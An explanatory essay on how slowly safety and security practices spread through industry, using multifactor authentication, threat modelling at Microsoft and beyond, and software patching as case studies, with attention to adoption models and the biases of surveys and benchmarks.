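# How long safety engineering practices take to become standard in industry, and what drives their adoption

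## What counts as adoption, and how it is measured

A safety engineering practice is a repeatable activity meant to prevent or limit harm from a technical system. Examples include a pilot's pre-flight checklist and a company's routine for patching software. The term also covers security practices, which deal with harm from attackers. Safety practices usually start in one firm or profession and reach the rest of an industry years, sometimes decades, later. How long adoption takes is now also a question for artificial intelligence, where practices such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release are still new.

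Adoption can be slow even when firms know about a practice, can afford it and have good reason to think it works. One example is multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Google has offered it free to all account holders since 2011. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) examined accounts in Microsoft's login service for organisations that had shown suspicious activity, and found that more than 99.99% of those with multifactor authentication stayed secure during the investigation. Yet only 47% of UK businesses used it on any network or application in late 2025, according to the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

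### Five milestones

Adoption varied widely by business size. The figure was 90% among large businesses (250 staff or more) and 43% among micro businesses (fewer than ten). Micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses, excluding sole traders, so they largely determine the 47% average. Most large firms have therefore adopted the practice, although most firms overall have not. The time adoption took can be measured only for a specified population and between two specified points in time.

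Five milestones can serve as those points. The adoption lag is the time between any two of them.

| Milestone | What has happened | What usually dates it |
|---|---|---|
| First use | One firm or team does the work | Published papers, company histories |
| First company-wide mandate | One firm requires it of all its relevant staff | Internal policies and announcements |
| First legal or contractual requirement | A law, a regulator or a customer's contract obliges some firms to do it | Statutes, standards, contracts |
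| Use by most firms in a stated population | More than half of those firms do it in some form | Surveys and assessments |
| Adequate performance by most of them | More than half do it well enough to limit the harm | Inspections, measurements of live systems |

A regulator may require a practice when only a handful of firms follow it, or after most already do.

The measured length of adoption depends heavily on the milestones chosen, as hybrid corn, economists' classic case of slow adoption, shows. Breeders had the technique behind modern hybrid seed by 1918, and companies began selling the seed on a substantial scale in the early 1930s. Farmers in parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama reached that level only after 1948, as Griliches (1960) reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*. Counted from 1918, the lag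 is 18 years in those parts of Iowa and more than 30 in those parts of Alabama. But Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for being slow, because breeders had to develop separate strains for each locality and good ones reached the South only in the mid-1940s. A small company may similarly be waiting for a usable version of a security method that a firm with thousands of engineers designed for itself.

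### The logistic curve

Adoption tends to start slowly, speed up and then level off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, summarised this S-shape for each state and district with a logistic curve. In its simplest form, where everyone adopts in the end, the formula is:

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

F(t) is the share of the population that has adopted by time t, t0 is the date at which half of it has, and k is the speed of adoption. Rearranging the formula gives ln(F / (1 − F)) = k(t − t0), so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line over time. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, so the logarithm rises from −2.197 to +2.197, an increase of 4.39, which takes a time of 4.39/k.

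Suppose a practice takes 12 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. Then k is 4.39/12, or about 0.37, and the odds triple every three years, so adoption reaches 25% of firms after three years, 50% after six, 75% after nine and 90% after twelve. On the same curve, going from 1% to 10% takes six and a half years before that, when few people outside the field notice the practice. Adoption therefore takes 12 years if measured from 10%, but more than 18 if measured from 1%.

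The time an innovation takes to spread varies widely. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, recounts Edwin Mansfield's 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. Half of the firms had adopted the fastest-spreading innovation after 0.9 years and the slowest after 15, and the average was 7.8 years. Innovations spread faster when they paid for themselves sooner and cost less relative to a firm's assets. Safety practices probably spread more slowly than these figures suggest, because Mansfield counted only larger firms, every innovation eventually reached all of them, and most of the innovations were machines whose savings an owner could see in the accounts.

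The logistic curve also cannot represent a fall in adoption, because it only rises. In the UK survey, the share of small businesses (10 to 49 staff) that carried out cyber security risk assessments went from 41% to 48% and back to 41% over three successive years. DSIT does not follow the same firms from year to year, so the data cannot be used to identify which firms stopped. *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models* (Knudson, 1991) compared the standard curve with a model that allows for users abandoning a technology, changes in the technology itself and changes in the final level of adoption. The more flexible model fitted data on semi-dwarf wheat in the United States better.

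That final level is a guess until the practice stops spreading. Hybrid corn stopped at roughly 30 to 60% of acreage in the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota because it was unprofitable on much of that land. It may also make sense for some safety practices to stop short of universal use.

When a law mandates a practice from a fixed date, many firms may start in the same few months, a jump that a value of k estimated from earlier years would not predict. Counting adopters can also overstate how widely a practice is used. Almost no Iowa farmer planted all of his corn acreage with hybrid seed in the first year he tried it, so the share of farmers who had tried the seed was well above the share of corn land planted with it. Similarly, most surveys will count a software company as an adopter if it does threat modelling on one product out of forty. Threat modelling means examining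 a design for what could go wrong before an attacker finds it.

### Why firms adopt late

Incentives may explain why firms delay adopting practices that would save society more than they cost. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity owes at least as much to perverse incentives as to technical failings. He began with cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and banks grew careless until waves of fraud hit them. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Four countries make a small sample, and their banks differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if firms protect themselves mainly against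 losses they have to bear.

The costs of poor security often fall on somebody else. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which a computer owner might pay $100 for software that protects the machine but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using it to flood Amazon with traffic. British firms' own estimates of their losses are consistent with this. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, DSIT found a median perceived cost of £0 for the most disruptive one, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. These are the victims' rough guesses, and a survey of this size catches few of the rare, very expensive incidents. Still, a manager who expects the firm to lose nothing has little self-interested reason to improve security quickly, even though a leak may harm the customers whose data it exposes.

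Buyers cannot tell which suppliers are careful, so they cannot reward them for it. Anderson explains this with George Akerlof's model of the used-car market. Suppose 100 good cars are worth $3,000 each, 100 bad ones are worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. At that price the owners of good cars keep them, buyers notice that only bad cars are on sale, and the price drops to $1,000. Software buyers have much the same problem. In the UK survey, 22% of businesses gave cyber security a large role when they bought software, while 38% called it no major concern because they bought from established companies. These businesses relied on the brand because they could not assess the code. Outside certification is the usual remedy, but Anderson had seen it fail under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, because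 the vendor pays the evaluator and can shop around for a lenient one.

Being first to market is also profitable. People want the software that other people use, and switching is expensive, so an early leader tends to stay ahead. Strict security slows a product down and makes work harder for the outside programmers whose applications attract users. Anderson therefore considered it "perfectly rational" in many such markets to ship early and fix problems in a later version.

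These arguments explain a lot, but they don't fully explain the slow adoption of multifactor authentication, because a stolen login hurts the firm itself first. Some of that delay must have more ordinary causes. The person looking after cyber security held an IT job in only 3% of micro businesses. Usually it was the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager, who also had to run the business.

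Sociologists have another explanation for why firms adopt practices, in which profit matters less. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three pressures that make organisations in the same field resemble one another. The first is coercion by those with power over a firm, such as a government or a large customer. The second is imitation, which occurs when nobody is sure what works and copying a respected rival looks safe. The third is professional norms, which spread because security staff who took the same courses and hold the same certificates bring the same habits to each new employer.

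The economists and the sociologists disagree about whether profit or conformity drives adoption, and this can be checked. Griliches found that two measures of profitability, corn yield per acre and corn acres per farm, accounted for much of the regional difference in how fast farmers switched to hybrid corn. Indexes of living standards did not help to explain the differences between states, though he conceded that poor farmers had poor corn land so often that the data could barely separate the two. DiMaggio and Powell contended that the main force shaping organisations had moved from the competitive market to the state and the professions. Corn suits the economists' explanation because a farmer sees the extra yield at harvest. A firm that avoids a breach cannot easily tell good security from luck, and when the payoff is that hard to observe, coercion and imitation have more scope to influence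 adoption. Adoption driven by profit should speed up as tools get cheaper and losses grow, whereas adoption driven by conformity should cluster around new laws, contract terms and the conduct of prominent firms, even when losses have hardly changed.

### Adoption on paper

A firm under pressure to conform may adopt a practice only symbolically, having it on paper without doing the work that would make it effective. Meyer and Rowan, in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977), argued that organisations leave gaps between their formal structures and their actual work because full conformity would interfere with that work. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm company's sticker in the window but no alarm.

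Angst and colleagues then looked for the equivalent in more than 5,000 American hospitals, using records of 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. They used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over time. In the group they labelled symbolic adopters, which tended to be smaller, older and for-profit, more security technology was associated with a rising likelihood of a breach. In the other group, the likelihood levelled off after a year or more.

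The researchers inferred symbolic adoption from breach records and from traits such as size and ownership; nobody observed whether staff used the tools. They measured security by counting technologies, each with equal weight. More tools also help a hospital notice breaches, which could explain part of the pattern. The study is better evidence that counting purchases is a poor way to measure protection than of how common symbolic adoption is. Firms under the most pressure to adopt a practice may be the likeliest to fake it, but *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, by Boxenbaum and Jonsson, found only a few studies of how pressure and faking are connected.

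### Kinds of evidence and their biases

Most adoption figures come from surveys, and the British survey is better than most. It uses a random sample of 2,112 businesses, reached mainly by telephone, and the margin of error for the whole sample is at most 2.6 percentage points. DSIT still lists several weaknesses in its technical report. Respondents may give answers that make their firm look good, firms that have suffered a serious incident may decline to take part, and nobody can report an attack that went unnoticed. The first of these probably inflates adoption figures. Respondents may also not know the answer. Interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, but 22% of businesses still could not say whether they had cyber insurance.

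Surveys are even weaker as a record of long trends. The British government also ran surveys from 2012 to 2015, but firms chose whether to join them online, large businesses dominated the sample, and the questions differed from those in the other series. Combining the two series would make a change of method look like a change in behaviour, and DSIT rules out any comparison between them.

Interviews can reveal why a firm has not adopted a practice, which adoption percentages cannot. In one of the 44 interviews DSIT's researchers held, a large transport company said it had turned down cyber insurance because it preferred to spend on recovering quickly. In a table of percentages, that firm appears to be behind on adoption. But 44 interviews cannot show how common such reasoning is, and the people who agreed to be interviewed had already agreed to answer the survey.

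A third source is outside assessment of firms that volunteer for it. One example is BSIMM, a study repeated since 2008 of the software security activities that participating firms carry out. An assessor can ask to see the work, which a telephone interviewer cannot. But the sample includes only firms that cared enough to join, so the results probably overstate adoption across the industry. Certificates have a similar bias. In the UK survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas covered by the government-backed Cyber Essentials scheme, but only 5% held its certificate. Some of that gap may come from businesses overstating their controls, and some surely comes from ignorance of the scheme, since only 17% of businesses recognised its name.

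Measurements of live systems do not depend on self-reports. Meyer and colleagues used login records to see whether an account used a second login step and whether an intruder got in. Researchers who scan computers for a known flaw can calculate its patch half-life, the time it takes to fix half of the affected systems. Such measurements are the best evidence for the fifth milestone, adequate performance, but they cover only the systems that researchers can observe. The login study covered only one supplier's customers, and only accounts that had already shown suspicious activity. Meyer and colleagues also worked for that supplier, which makes one of the authentication apps they found to be better than text messages.

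## Threat modelling: from one company's method to an uneven norm

The early history of threat modelling is well documented. Two Microsoft employees gave the method its best-known form in 1999, the company made it compulsory for most of its software about five years later, and its engineers then published a detailed account of the process. It is much less clear how far the practice has spread since then.

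Threat modelling exists because some security problems are mistakes in the design. A scanning tool can often find a coding flaw, such as a missing check on the length of an input. But if a designer decides that a help desk may reset the password of any caller who knows the customer's date of birth, a scan will find nothing wrong, because the code does what the designer wanted.

### Four questions and six categories

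*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) describes threat modelling through four questions associated with the security engineer Adam Shostack. A team asks what it is building, what could go wrong with it, what to do about that, and whether it has done the job well enough.

An online shop might have a page where customers can reset a forgotten password. The customer enters an email address. The shop's server creates a secret code, stores it in a database and emails the customer a link containing the code. Anyone who opens the link can choose a new password for the account.

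To answer the first question, the team draws a diagram of the customer's browser, the server, the database and the outside company that delivers the email, with arrows showing the data that moves between them. It also marks where data arrives from something the shop does not control.

For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a mnemonic for six categories of threat. The table applies each category to the reset page.

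| Category | Meaning | Threat to the reset page | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An attacker asks for a reset on a customer's account and guesses the code | Long random codes that expire quickly and work once |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An attacker with a valid code alters the account name sent along with the new password | The server looks up the account from the code and ignores the name |
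| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A customer denies having changed the password before a disputed order | A protected log of every request and change |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | The page replies "no such account", which shows who is a customer | The same reply for every address |
| Denial of service | Making a system unusable | A script requests thousands of resets and clogs the email service | A limit on requests per address and per sender |
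| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | An outsider resets an administrator's password through the public page | A separate procedure for administrators |

The last column lists answers to the third question, though a team may also decide to accept a threat. Giving the same reply for every address confuses customers who have mistyped theirs, so a shoe shop might reasonably accept the leak, but an addiction clinic should not. To answer the fourth question, testers try the attacks in the table, and the team returns to the diagram whenever the design changes, for example when someone proposes sending codes by text message.

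Even this small design takes some effort to model. It has four components and about five data flows, so a team that considered all six categories for each would have 54 questions to answer. One practitioner told Verreydt and colleagues that the time required rose steeply as an application gained flows. Gary McGraw, a software security consultant, argued in an InformIT column that scanning tools could not automate the search for design flaws, and that this search required rare expertise.

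### From a memo to a company rule

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced STRIDE in an April 1999 internal Microsoft memo called *The threats to our products*. This is the method's usual start date and the first-use milestone here, although the memo shows only that they proposed the method.

Microsoft's security effort was modest at the time. Lipner (2010), the Microsoft director responsible for security engineering strategy, recalled in his talk *The Security Development Lifecycle* that the company's programme to secure Windows began with three managers assigned to review it. A larger effort began in early 2002, after the computer worms of 2001 and a memo from Bill Gates that put security first. In a series of "security pushes", whole product teams stopped their normal work, took training, built threat models, reviewed code and tried to break their own software.

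The pushes came late in development. Windows Server 2003 had already reached its testing phase, when design changes are expensive. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) called this timing a historical accident, but they still thought a late push was worth keeping because it let teams examine old code that nobody had touched for the new version.

The Security Development Lifecycle, or SDL, followed in July 2004. It spread the same work over the life of a product. A team first gets an adviser from the central security group, who stays with it until release. During design, the team limits the features that an attacker can reach and builds a threat model for each component, listing what needs protection, how someone could get at it and how likely harm is. Programmers then follow coding standards, run scanning tools and test the software with malformed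 inputs, concentrating on the parts that the team identified as risky in its threat models. The team holds a security push during testing. Two to six months before completion, the central group does a Final Security Review. After release, the team investigates reported flaws and looks for their causes, so that it can correct the process as well as the product.

The rule covered software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was likely to be used in an organisation. A stand-alone game for very young children was exempt. Engineers on covered products also had to take security training every year. As late as March 2005, Lipner and Howard described the SDL as "becoming mandatory", so although the company-wide mandate has a start date, it is unclear when the rollout was complete. Lipner later called the first version "pretty rough".

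The method therefore took about five years to go from a memo to a requirement inside the company that invented it. Microsoft had the expertise and the money throughout, but top management's support came only during those years. Lipner and Howard thought the pushes would have been much more difficult without that support.

### Whether it worked at Microsoft

Lipner and Howard made three before-and-after comparisons using security bulletins, the public notices in which Microsoft announces a flaw and its fix. They counted the serious bulletins in the first year after release for Windows 2000, which Microsoft had built without the SDL, and for Windows Server 2003, which had gone through most of it. For the database product SQL Server 2000, they compared the 24 months before and after an update that followed a security push. For the email product Exchange 2000, they used 18 months on each side.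 The counts fell in all three cases. The web server in Windows Server 2003 had only one bulletin in two years, for a component that was not installed by default.

These results are encouraging but weak as evidence. There was no comparison group of similar products that skipped the SDL over the same years, so nobody can tell how much the counts would have fallen without it. Bulletins also cover only flaws that somebody found and reported, and outside researchers do not search every product equally hard. In the SQL Server and Exchange comparisons, the product was older in the later period, so people may already have found its easiest flaws. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, so staff had to rate those bulletins afterwards. The people making the comparison worked for Microsoft and had helped build the programme. Lipner and Howard considered it premature to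 make conclusive claims, given the small samples and short periods.

The case for threat modelling in particular is weaker still, because Microsoft introduced training, code review, new tools and safer default settings for the same products at about the same time. Microsoft's central security team agreed that threat modelling was the most important part of the SDL, but Lipner and Howard presented this as the team's opinion, based on anecdote. They argued that a good threat model prevents flaws from entering the code, so a count of flaws found and fixed understates its value. This is plausible, but it makes the claim very hard to test, since nobody can count flaws that never existed. They added that threat modelling would achieve nothing if its results were ignored.

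In 2005, a manager at another company therefore had little evidence that the method worked beyond a respected firm's word. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to imitate others in this situation.

### Adoption outside Microsoft

Microsoft made its method easy for other companies to copy. Its press published books on secure design and threat modelling, and in 2008 the company released the free SDL Threat Modeling Tool, which guides users through drawing the diagram and analysing the threats. Lipner presented it as a way for any software architect to do what had previously needed an expert. By 2010 there was also a simplified SDL that did not depend on Microsoft's products and was meant to suit organisations of any size.

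Microsoft had the most reason to track adoption of the SDL, but six years after the mandate it still could not estimate how widely the process was used. In June 2010 Lipner showed a slide about who used the SDL that read "Short answer: we don't know". People could download the tools without registering. Microsoft had helped some large organisations adopt the process, mostly in private, and a few other users, large and small, had reported using it.

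The best series of numbers comes from BSIMM, which McGraw helped to create. The two companies behind it sold software security products and services (Dark Reading, *Fortify Cigital Release Software Security Program Benchmarks*, 2009), so they stood to gain if more firms took the subject seriously. But BSIMM describes what firms do without recommending practices, and its method has changed little between editions.

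In *Nine Things Everybody Does*, McGraw, Chess and Migues say they knew of 24 large software security programmes and chose the nine they considered most advanced, including Microsoft's, as their first participants. All three attended each interview with the executive in charge, separately listed what the firm did, and then reconciled their lists, which produced 110 activities. According to *Building Security In Maturity Model* (McGraw and Chess, 2009), the nine firms had a median of 5,000 software developers, and even the newest programme was two and a half years old.

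Later editions added firms that wanted to measure themselves. *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* (McGraw, Migues and West, 2018) covers 120 firms with a median of 900 developers and excludes assessments more than 42 months old. Every participant had a group responsible for software security, which makes these firms unusual. In Visual Studio Magazine's *First Databased Security Maturity Model Released* (2009), one of the original investigators admitted that they did not know how the model applied to smaller companies.

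BSIMM has no single activity called threat modelling. Three of its activities come close to different degrees:

- **AA1.1, security feature review.** Reviewers look at features such as login, access control and encryption, and check the design for problems that would make them fail.
- **AA1.2, design review for high-risk applications.** Experienced reviewers try to break the design of a few important applications, then produce a list of flaws and a plan for dealing with them.
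- **AA2.1, a defined process for analysing designs.** The firm has a documented, standard way to think about attacks, rigorous enough that it can teach the method to people outside the security group. STRIDE is one of the two examples given.

A feature review of the reset page would examine how the server generates its secret codes. It could easily miss the flood of emails or the reply that reveals who is a customer, since neither involves a security feature. AA1.2 amounts to threat modelling by experts on selected products, and AA2.1 is closest to what Microsoft required.

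The next table combines the 2018 figures with those for the fifteenth and sixteenth editions of the study, which the security company Black Duck now runs. The fifteenth-edition figures come from Black Duck's summary, *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*. The sixteenth edition, the *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), appeared in January and covers 111 organisations.

| Activity | 2018 edition, 120 firms | 2025 edition, 121 firms | 2026 edition, 111 firms |
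|---|---|---|---|
| Security feature review (AA1.1) | 101 (84%) | 99 (82%) | 89 (80%) |
| Design review for high-risk applications (AA1.2) | 33 (28%) | 56 (46%) | 51 (46%) |
| Defined process for analysing designs (AA2.1) | 15 (13%) | 37 (31%) | 35 (32%) |

The first row supports calling threat modelling standard, but the third gives reason for doubt. In 2018, nineteen years after the STRIDE memo, only one in eight of these security-minded firms had a defined process. The odds of having one rose from 1 to 7 that year to about 1 to 2.2 in 2026, a little more than tripling in about seven and a half years. If they kept rising at that rate along a logistic curve, half of the firms would have a defined process in about five more years. I would not put much weight on that projection, because the share hardly moved between the last two editions and the participants keep changing. Black Duck's *BSIMM14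 Report* (2023), for example, added 23 firms and dropped 23 others whose data had become too old.

The first edition shows how much the choice of firms affects the results. In all nine of the original firms, the security group led the analysis of designs. In 2018 only 27 of 120 firms did this. Few of the original nine are likely to have given up the practice, but the study had expanded from a handful of leaders to a broader group. None of the three activities in the table was on the list of things that all nine firms did, so each was missing from at least one firm. McGraw and Chess included the difficulty of analysing designs among the ten surprises of the first study.

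The 120 firms in the 2018 edition had almost 136,000 applications, an average of more than 1,100 each. A firm could qualify for AA1.2 by reviewing a few of the riskiest.

Security Compass' *The 2025 state of threat modeling and security by design* (2025) reports much higher adoption than BSIMM does. About two-thirds of respondents said that their company did threat modelling on at least half of its applications. The survey covered large software developers, so its population should resemble BSIMM's. BSIMM's lower figures deserve more trust, however, because survey respondents may have counted any conversation about threats, while a BSIMM assessor looks for a specific activity. Security Compass also sells threat modelling software, so it benefits if potential customers believe that their competitors already do threat modelling.

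### Inside seven Dutch organisations

Between August 2022 and February 2023, Verreydt and colleagues interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven Dutch organisations, each with thousands of employees, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. The Dutch government's cyber security centre paid for the study and supplied the contacts, and the researchers asked for people directly involved in threat modelling. The sample therefore cannot show how many organisations use threat modelling, but it is useful for learning when and why organisations adopt it.

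Most of the organisations had begun threat modelling only five or six years earlier, around 2017, some 18 years after the memo. Their security teams introduced the practice, often on the initiative of someone who had worked as a penetration tester, breaking into systems to expose their weaknesses. Participants named no specific trigger. They had heard about the technique and its benefits, read about it and gradually taught themselves. One organisation hired an outside expert to get started.

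The adoption of threat modelling looks most like the spread of a professional norm. Thirteen people's recollections can't rule out other causes, because a security specialist may not know why management approved time for it. But if a breach or a new law had forced the change, someone would probably have mentioned it.

The organisations rarely made threat modelling compulsory, except for some sensitive applications. Several participants feared that developers would treat a requirement as a formality and stop writing down what they found. Microsoft had made threat modelling mandatory, but it also provided annual training, a personal adviser for each team and an independent review before release, which made a worthless threat model harder to hide. Few of the Dutch security teams had the staff for that, and one said it had too many development teams to support.

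Participants agreed that teams should start early and revisit their models, but most did the exercise only once. Security teams were working through a backlog of high-risk applications, many of which were already in use and could no longer be fundamentally redesigned. Software documentation was often out of date, so a session might begin with an hour of correcting the diagram. The development team was usually responsible for acting on the results, but its manager might have other priorities. Participants credited one threat model, made while an organisation was buying software, with later preventing a ransomware attack. Several valued the sessions mainly for teaching developers to think about attackers, a benefit that counting completed models would not measure.

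### Requirements, and the milestones still ahead

Customers began asking about threat modelling before governments did. FS-ISAC (2015), the financial industry's organisation for sharing security information, included it in the first practice area of a scheme for assessing software suppliers. This shows organised customer pressure by 2015, but not necessarily a contractual requirement, because a bank could use the scheme without writing threat modelling into a contract. An earlier contract may well have required it, but most contracts are private.

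The US government endorsed threat modelling in 2021. An executive order in May told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, to set minimum standards for how developers test their software. NIST published them in July and issued a fuller report in October. The report recommends eleven techniques, the first of which is threat modelling, as a way to look for security problems in the design. It does not by itself oblige private companies to use them.

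Threat modelling is closer to a legal requirement for medical devices. Since March 2023, a manufacturer that asks the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a new device with software and an internet connection has had to show that it has processes to keep the device reasonably secure. The statute does not mention threat modelling, but the FDA's guidance of September 2023 recommends that manufacturers submit their threat models with the application. The guidance is not binding, but companies that need the agency's approval to sell their devices have good reason to follow it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to a far wider range of products. It requires manufacturers to assess cyber security risks and use the results in their designs, but lets them choose the method.

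The third milestone has therefore been only partly reached, 24 years after the memo if one counts the American device rules. Both laws require a result that is hard to achieve without something like threat modelling, so a manufacturer can still do it under another name or produce a thin document for the regulator.

Whether most firms practise threat modelling depends on how it is defined. Most BSIMM participants review their security features, and have done so since at least 2018. Fewer than half review the designs of their riskiest applications, and fewer than a third have a defined method. Since these firms care more about software security than most, the majority of all software companies almost certainly do not meet the stricter definitions either.

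No survey has measured whether firms across an industry do threat modelling adequately. Researchers would have to compare firms' threat models with the flaws later found in the same products, but firms seldom publish either their threat models or the design mistakes those models missed.

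## Patching: a universal policy that is still carried out late

Patching deals with the flaws that threat modelling fails to keep out of a product. It means installing a supplier's correction for a known flaw in software already in use, so suppliers have to issue corrections and users have to install them. Suppliers began issuing them routinely in the early 2000s. Users have accepted for just as long that they should install them, but many still do so weeks or months late, and some never do.

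### How suppliers made corrections routine

Customers first put pressure on software makers, and over three years forced them to respond faster to flaws, according to Neowin's November 2002 report *Security holes aren't being filled*. At the time, Microsoft released each patch when it was ready, so administrators could not plan the work of installing them.

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that spreads by itself, attacked Microsoft's database software and reached most of its victims in the first ten minutes (Seltzer, 2003, *We Dont Need No Stinkin Patches!*). Microsoft had published the fix six months earlier. Some critics took the worm as proof that the company's approach to patching had failed, a conclusion Seltzer thought irrational.

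That October, Microsoft switched to releasing patches monthly, usually on the second Tuesday, which administrators came to call Patch Tuesday. A fixed date lets a company schedule staff and test several patches together. But a finished patch may wait weeks for release, and attackers know when to start comparing the old code with the new. Oracle adopted a quarterly schedule in January 2005.

Automatic updating took longer. Microsoft offered it in Windows Me in 2000, urged all Windows XP users to turn it on in 2004, and in 2015 released a home edition of Windows 10 with no simple way to turn it off. Even within one company's products, it took 15 years to go from optional to nearly mandatory. Businesses kept more control because many want to test updates before installing them.

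### What users promised to do

NIST published guidance on handling patches in 2002. In December 2004, the payment card companies' joint security standard began contractually requiring businesses that handled card data to install relevant security patches within a month.

Written deadlines are still far from universal. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites the British government's finding that only 32% of UK businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The figure probably understates how many patch quickly, since a small firm whose laptops update themselves may have no written policy. It also doesn't measure whether the 32% followed their policies, which would require checking their machines.

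### Patch half-life

The simplest model of a patch half-life, the time it takes to fix half of the affected systems, assumes that users fix the same fraction of the remaining ones every day. With a half-life of h days, the share still exposed after t days is:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If h is 30 days, 89% of systems are still exposed on day 5, 50% on day 30 and 12.5% on day 90. An attacker who takes five days to build a working attack can therefore use it against the 89% that are still exposed.

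Real curves usually start steeper than this and then flatten, because some systems are patched faster than others. Suppose half of the systems have attentive owners and a half-life of 5 days, while the other half have a half-life of 100 days. Half of all the systems will be patched after about 16 days. Anyone who assumed a single half-life of 16 days would predict patching well for the first few weeks and badly after that.

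| Days since the correction | Exposed, if all systems had a 16-day half-life | Exposed, in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 27% | 41% |
| 90 | 2% | 27% |

By day 90 the attentive owners have patched, and nearly all of the systems still exposed belong to the slow half. Exposure lasts even longer if some owners never patch, or if staff set up new machines from old copies of the software. At the 2003 Black Hat security conference, Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security company Qualys presented a study suggesting that some flaws may persist on networks indefinitely (Brandt, 2003, *Security flaws under the microscope*).

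### Before and after a worm

*Security holes... Who cares?* (Rescorla, 2003) provides the clearest early measurement of how quickly servers are patched. On 30 July 2002 the makers of OpenSSL, free software that encrypts web traffic, announced a flaw that let an attacker take over a server. They released patches the same morning. Rescorla had searched Google for random words to find 891 servers that used OpenSSL, and he probed them several times a day. His test sent a message one byte too long, which a patched server rejected and an unpatched one accepted without harm.

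Administrators had fixed 23% of the servers after one week and less than a third after two. On day 27, about 60% were still vulnerable. If administrators had kept fixing 23% of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, about 36% would still have been vulnerable on day 27.

Rescorla fitted these results with a curve that has a floor:

V(t) = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60

V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable. The first term halves about every six days, so the administrators who responded to the announcement acted quickly. The 60 is the percentage of servers whose administrators did nothing. Measuring only the first group would give a half-life of six days, but the half-life for all the servers was more than 45 days.

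On day 45 the Slapper worm began using the flaw, and a second round of fixing started. The new curve levelled off at about a third of the servers. Rescorla thought administrators fell into three groups of roughly equal size: some act on the news of a flaw, some wait for an actual attack, and the rest do nothing. He warned that one event could not establish this. Sean Donelan had noticed a similar pattern, which he called the "40/40 rule" on a network operators' mailing list: about 40% patch before an attack exists and another 40% afterwards (Donelan (2004), in *AV/FW Adoption Sudies*). The remaining fifth do not patch, a somewhat smaller share than Rescorla found.

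Good maintenance beforehand was one of the better predictors of a quick fix. Administrators who had been running the latest stable version corrected 70% of their servers in the first four weeks, compared with 30 to 40% for slightly older versions and almost none for very old ones. Larger hosts also tended to patch faster. On day 27, 71% of servers at hosts with fewer than five machines in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with 15% at Verio, the largest hosting company. But Alabanza, another large host, fixed nothing until the worm appeared and then fixed everything.

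Administrators in general are probably less diligent about patching than those in this sample. People who install encryption software presumably care about security, and most of these ran Unix systems, which tended to attract experienced staff. They could also have worked around the flaw by editing one line of a settings file to switch off an obsolete version of the encryption protocol, but no more than ten of the servers ever showed signs of this change. Most suppliers' notices had not explained that it would help, so some of the delay may have come from confusion about what the fix involved.

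### Heartbleed

Websites fixed a later OpenSSL flaw, Heartbleed, much faster at first. The flaw became public in April 2014 and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between 24% and 55% of the popular websites offering encrypted connections had been vulnerable. When they began scanning two days after the announcement, the share had fallen to 11%, so more than half of the affected sites had already fixed the flaw.

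Progress then slowed, and about 3% of the sites were still vulnerable almost two months later. The researchers also emailed a random sample of the operators whose systems were still vulnerable, and these operators patched at a rate nearly 50% higher than those not yet contacted. Some of the operators who were slow to patch would therefore act if somebody told them.

Heartbleed had a name, a logo and front-page coverage, and the scans of popular websites covered operators with more staff than most. Industrial controllers and network equipment contained the same code, but their owners had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test the product's internal software. Murphy and Stone point out that some manufacturers had gone out of business. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to support connected products with security updates, but it cannot ensure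 updates for products whose manufacturer has gone bankrupt.

### The newest figures

Patching has recently become slower, at least for the flaws that matter most, which are those attackers are known to have used. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 13,000 organisations, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

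The other 74% includes many flaws that companies had partly fixed and others that they fixed later, so it is not the share they will never fix. A flaw corrected on 95 of a company's 100 computers, for example, does not count as fully fixed. If organisations completed only about a quarter of the fixes, the 43 days probably describes only those, and the true half-life would be longer.

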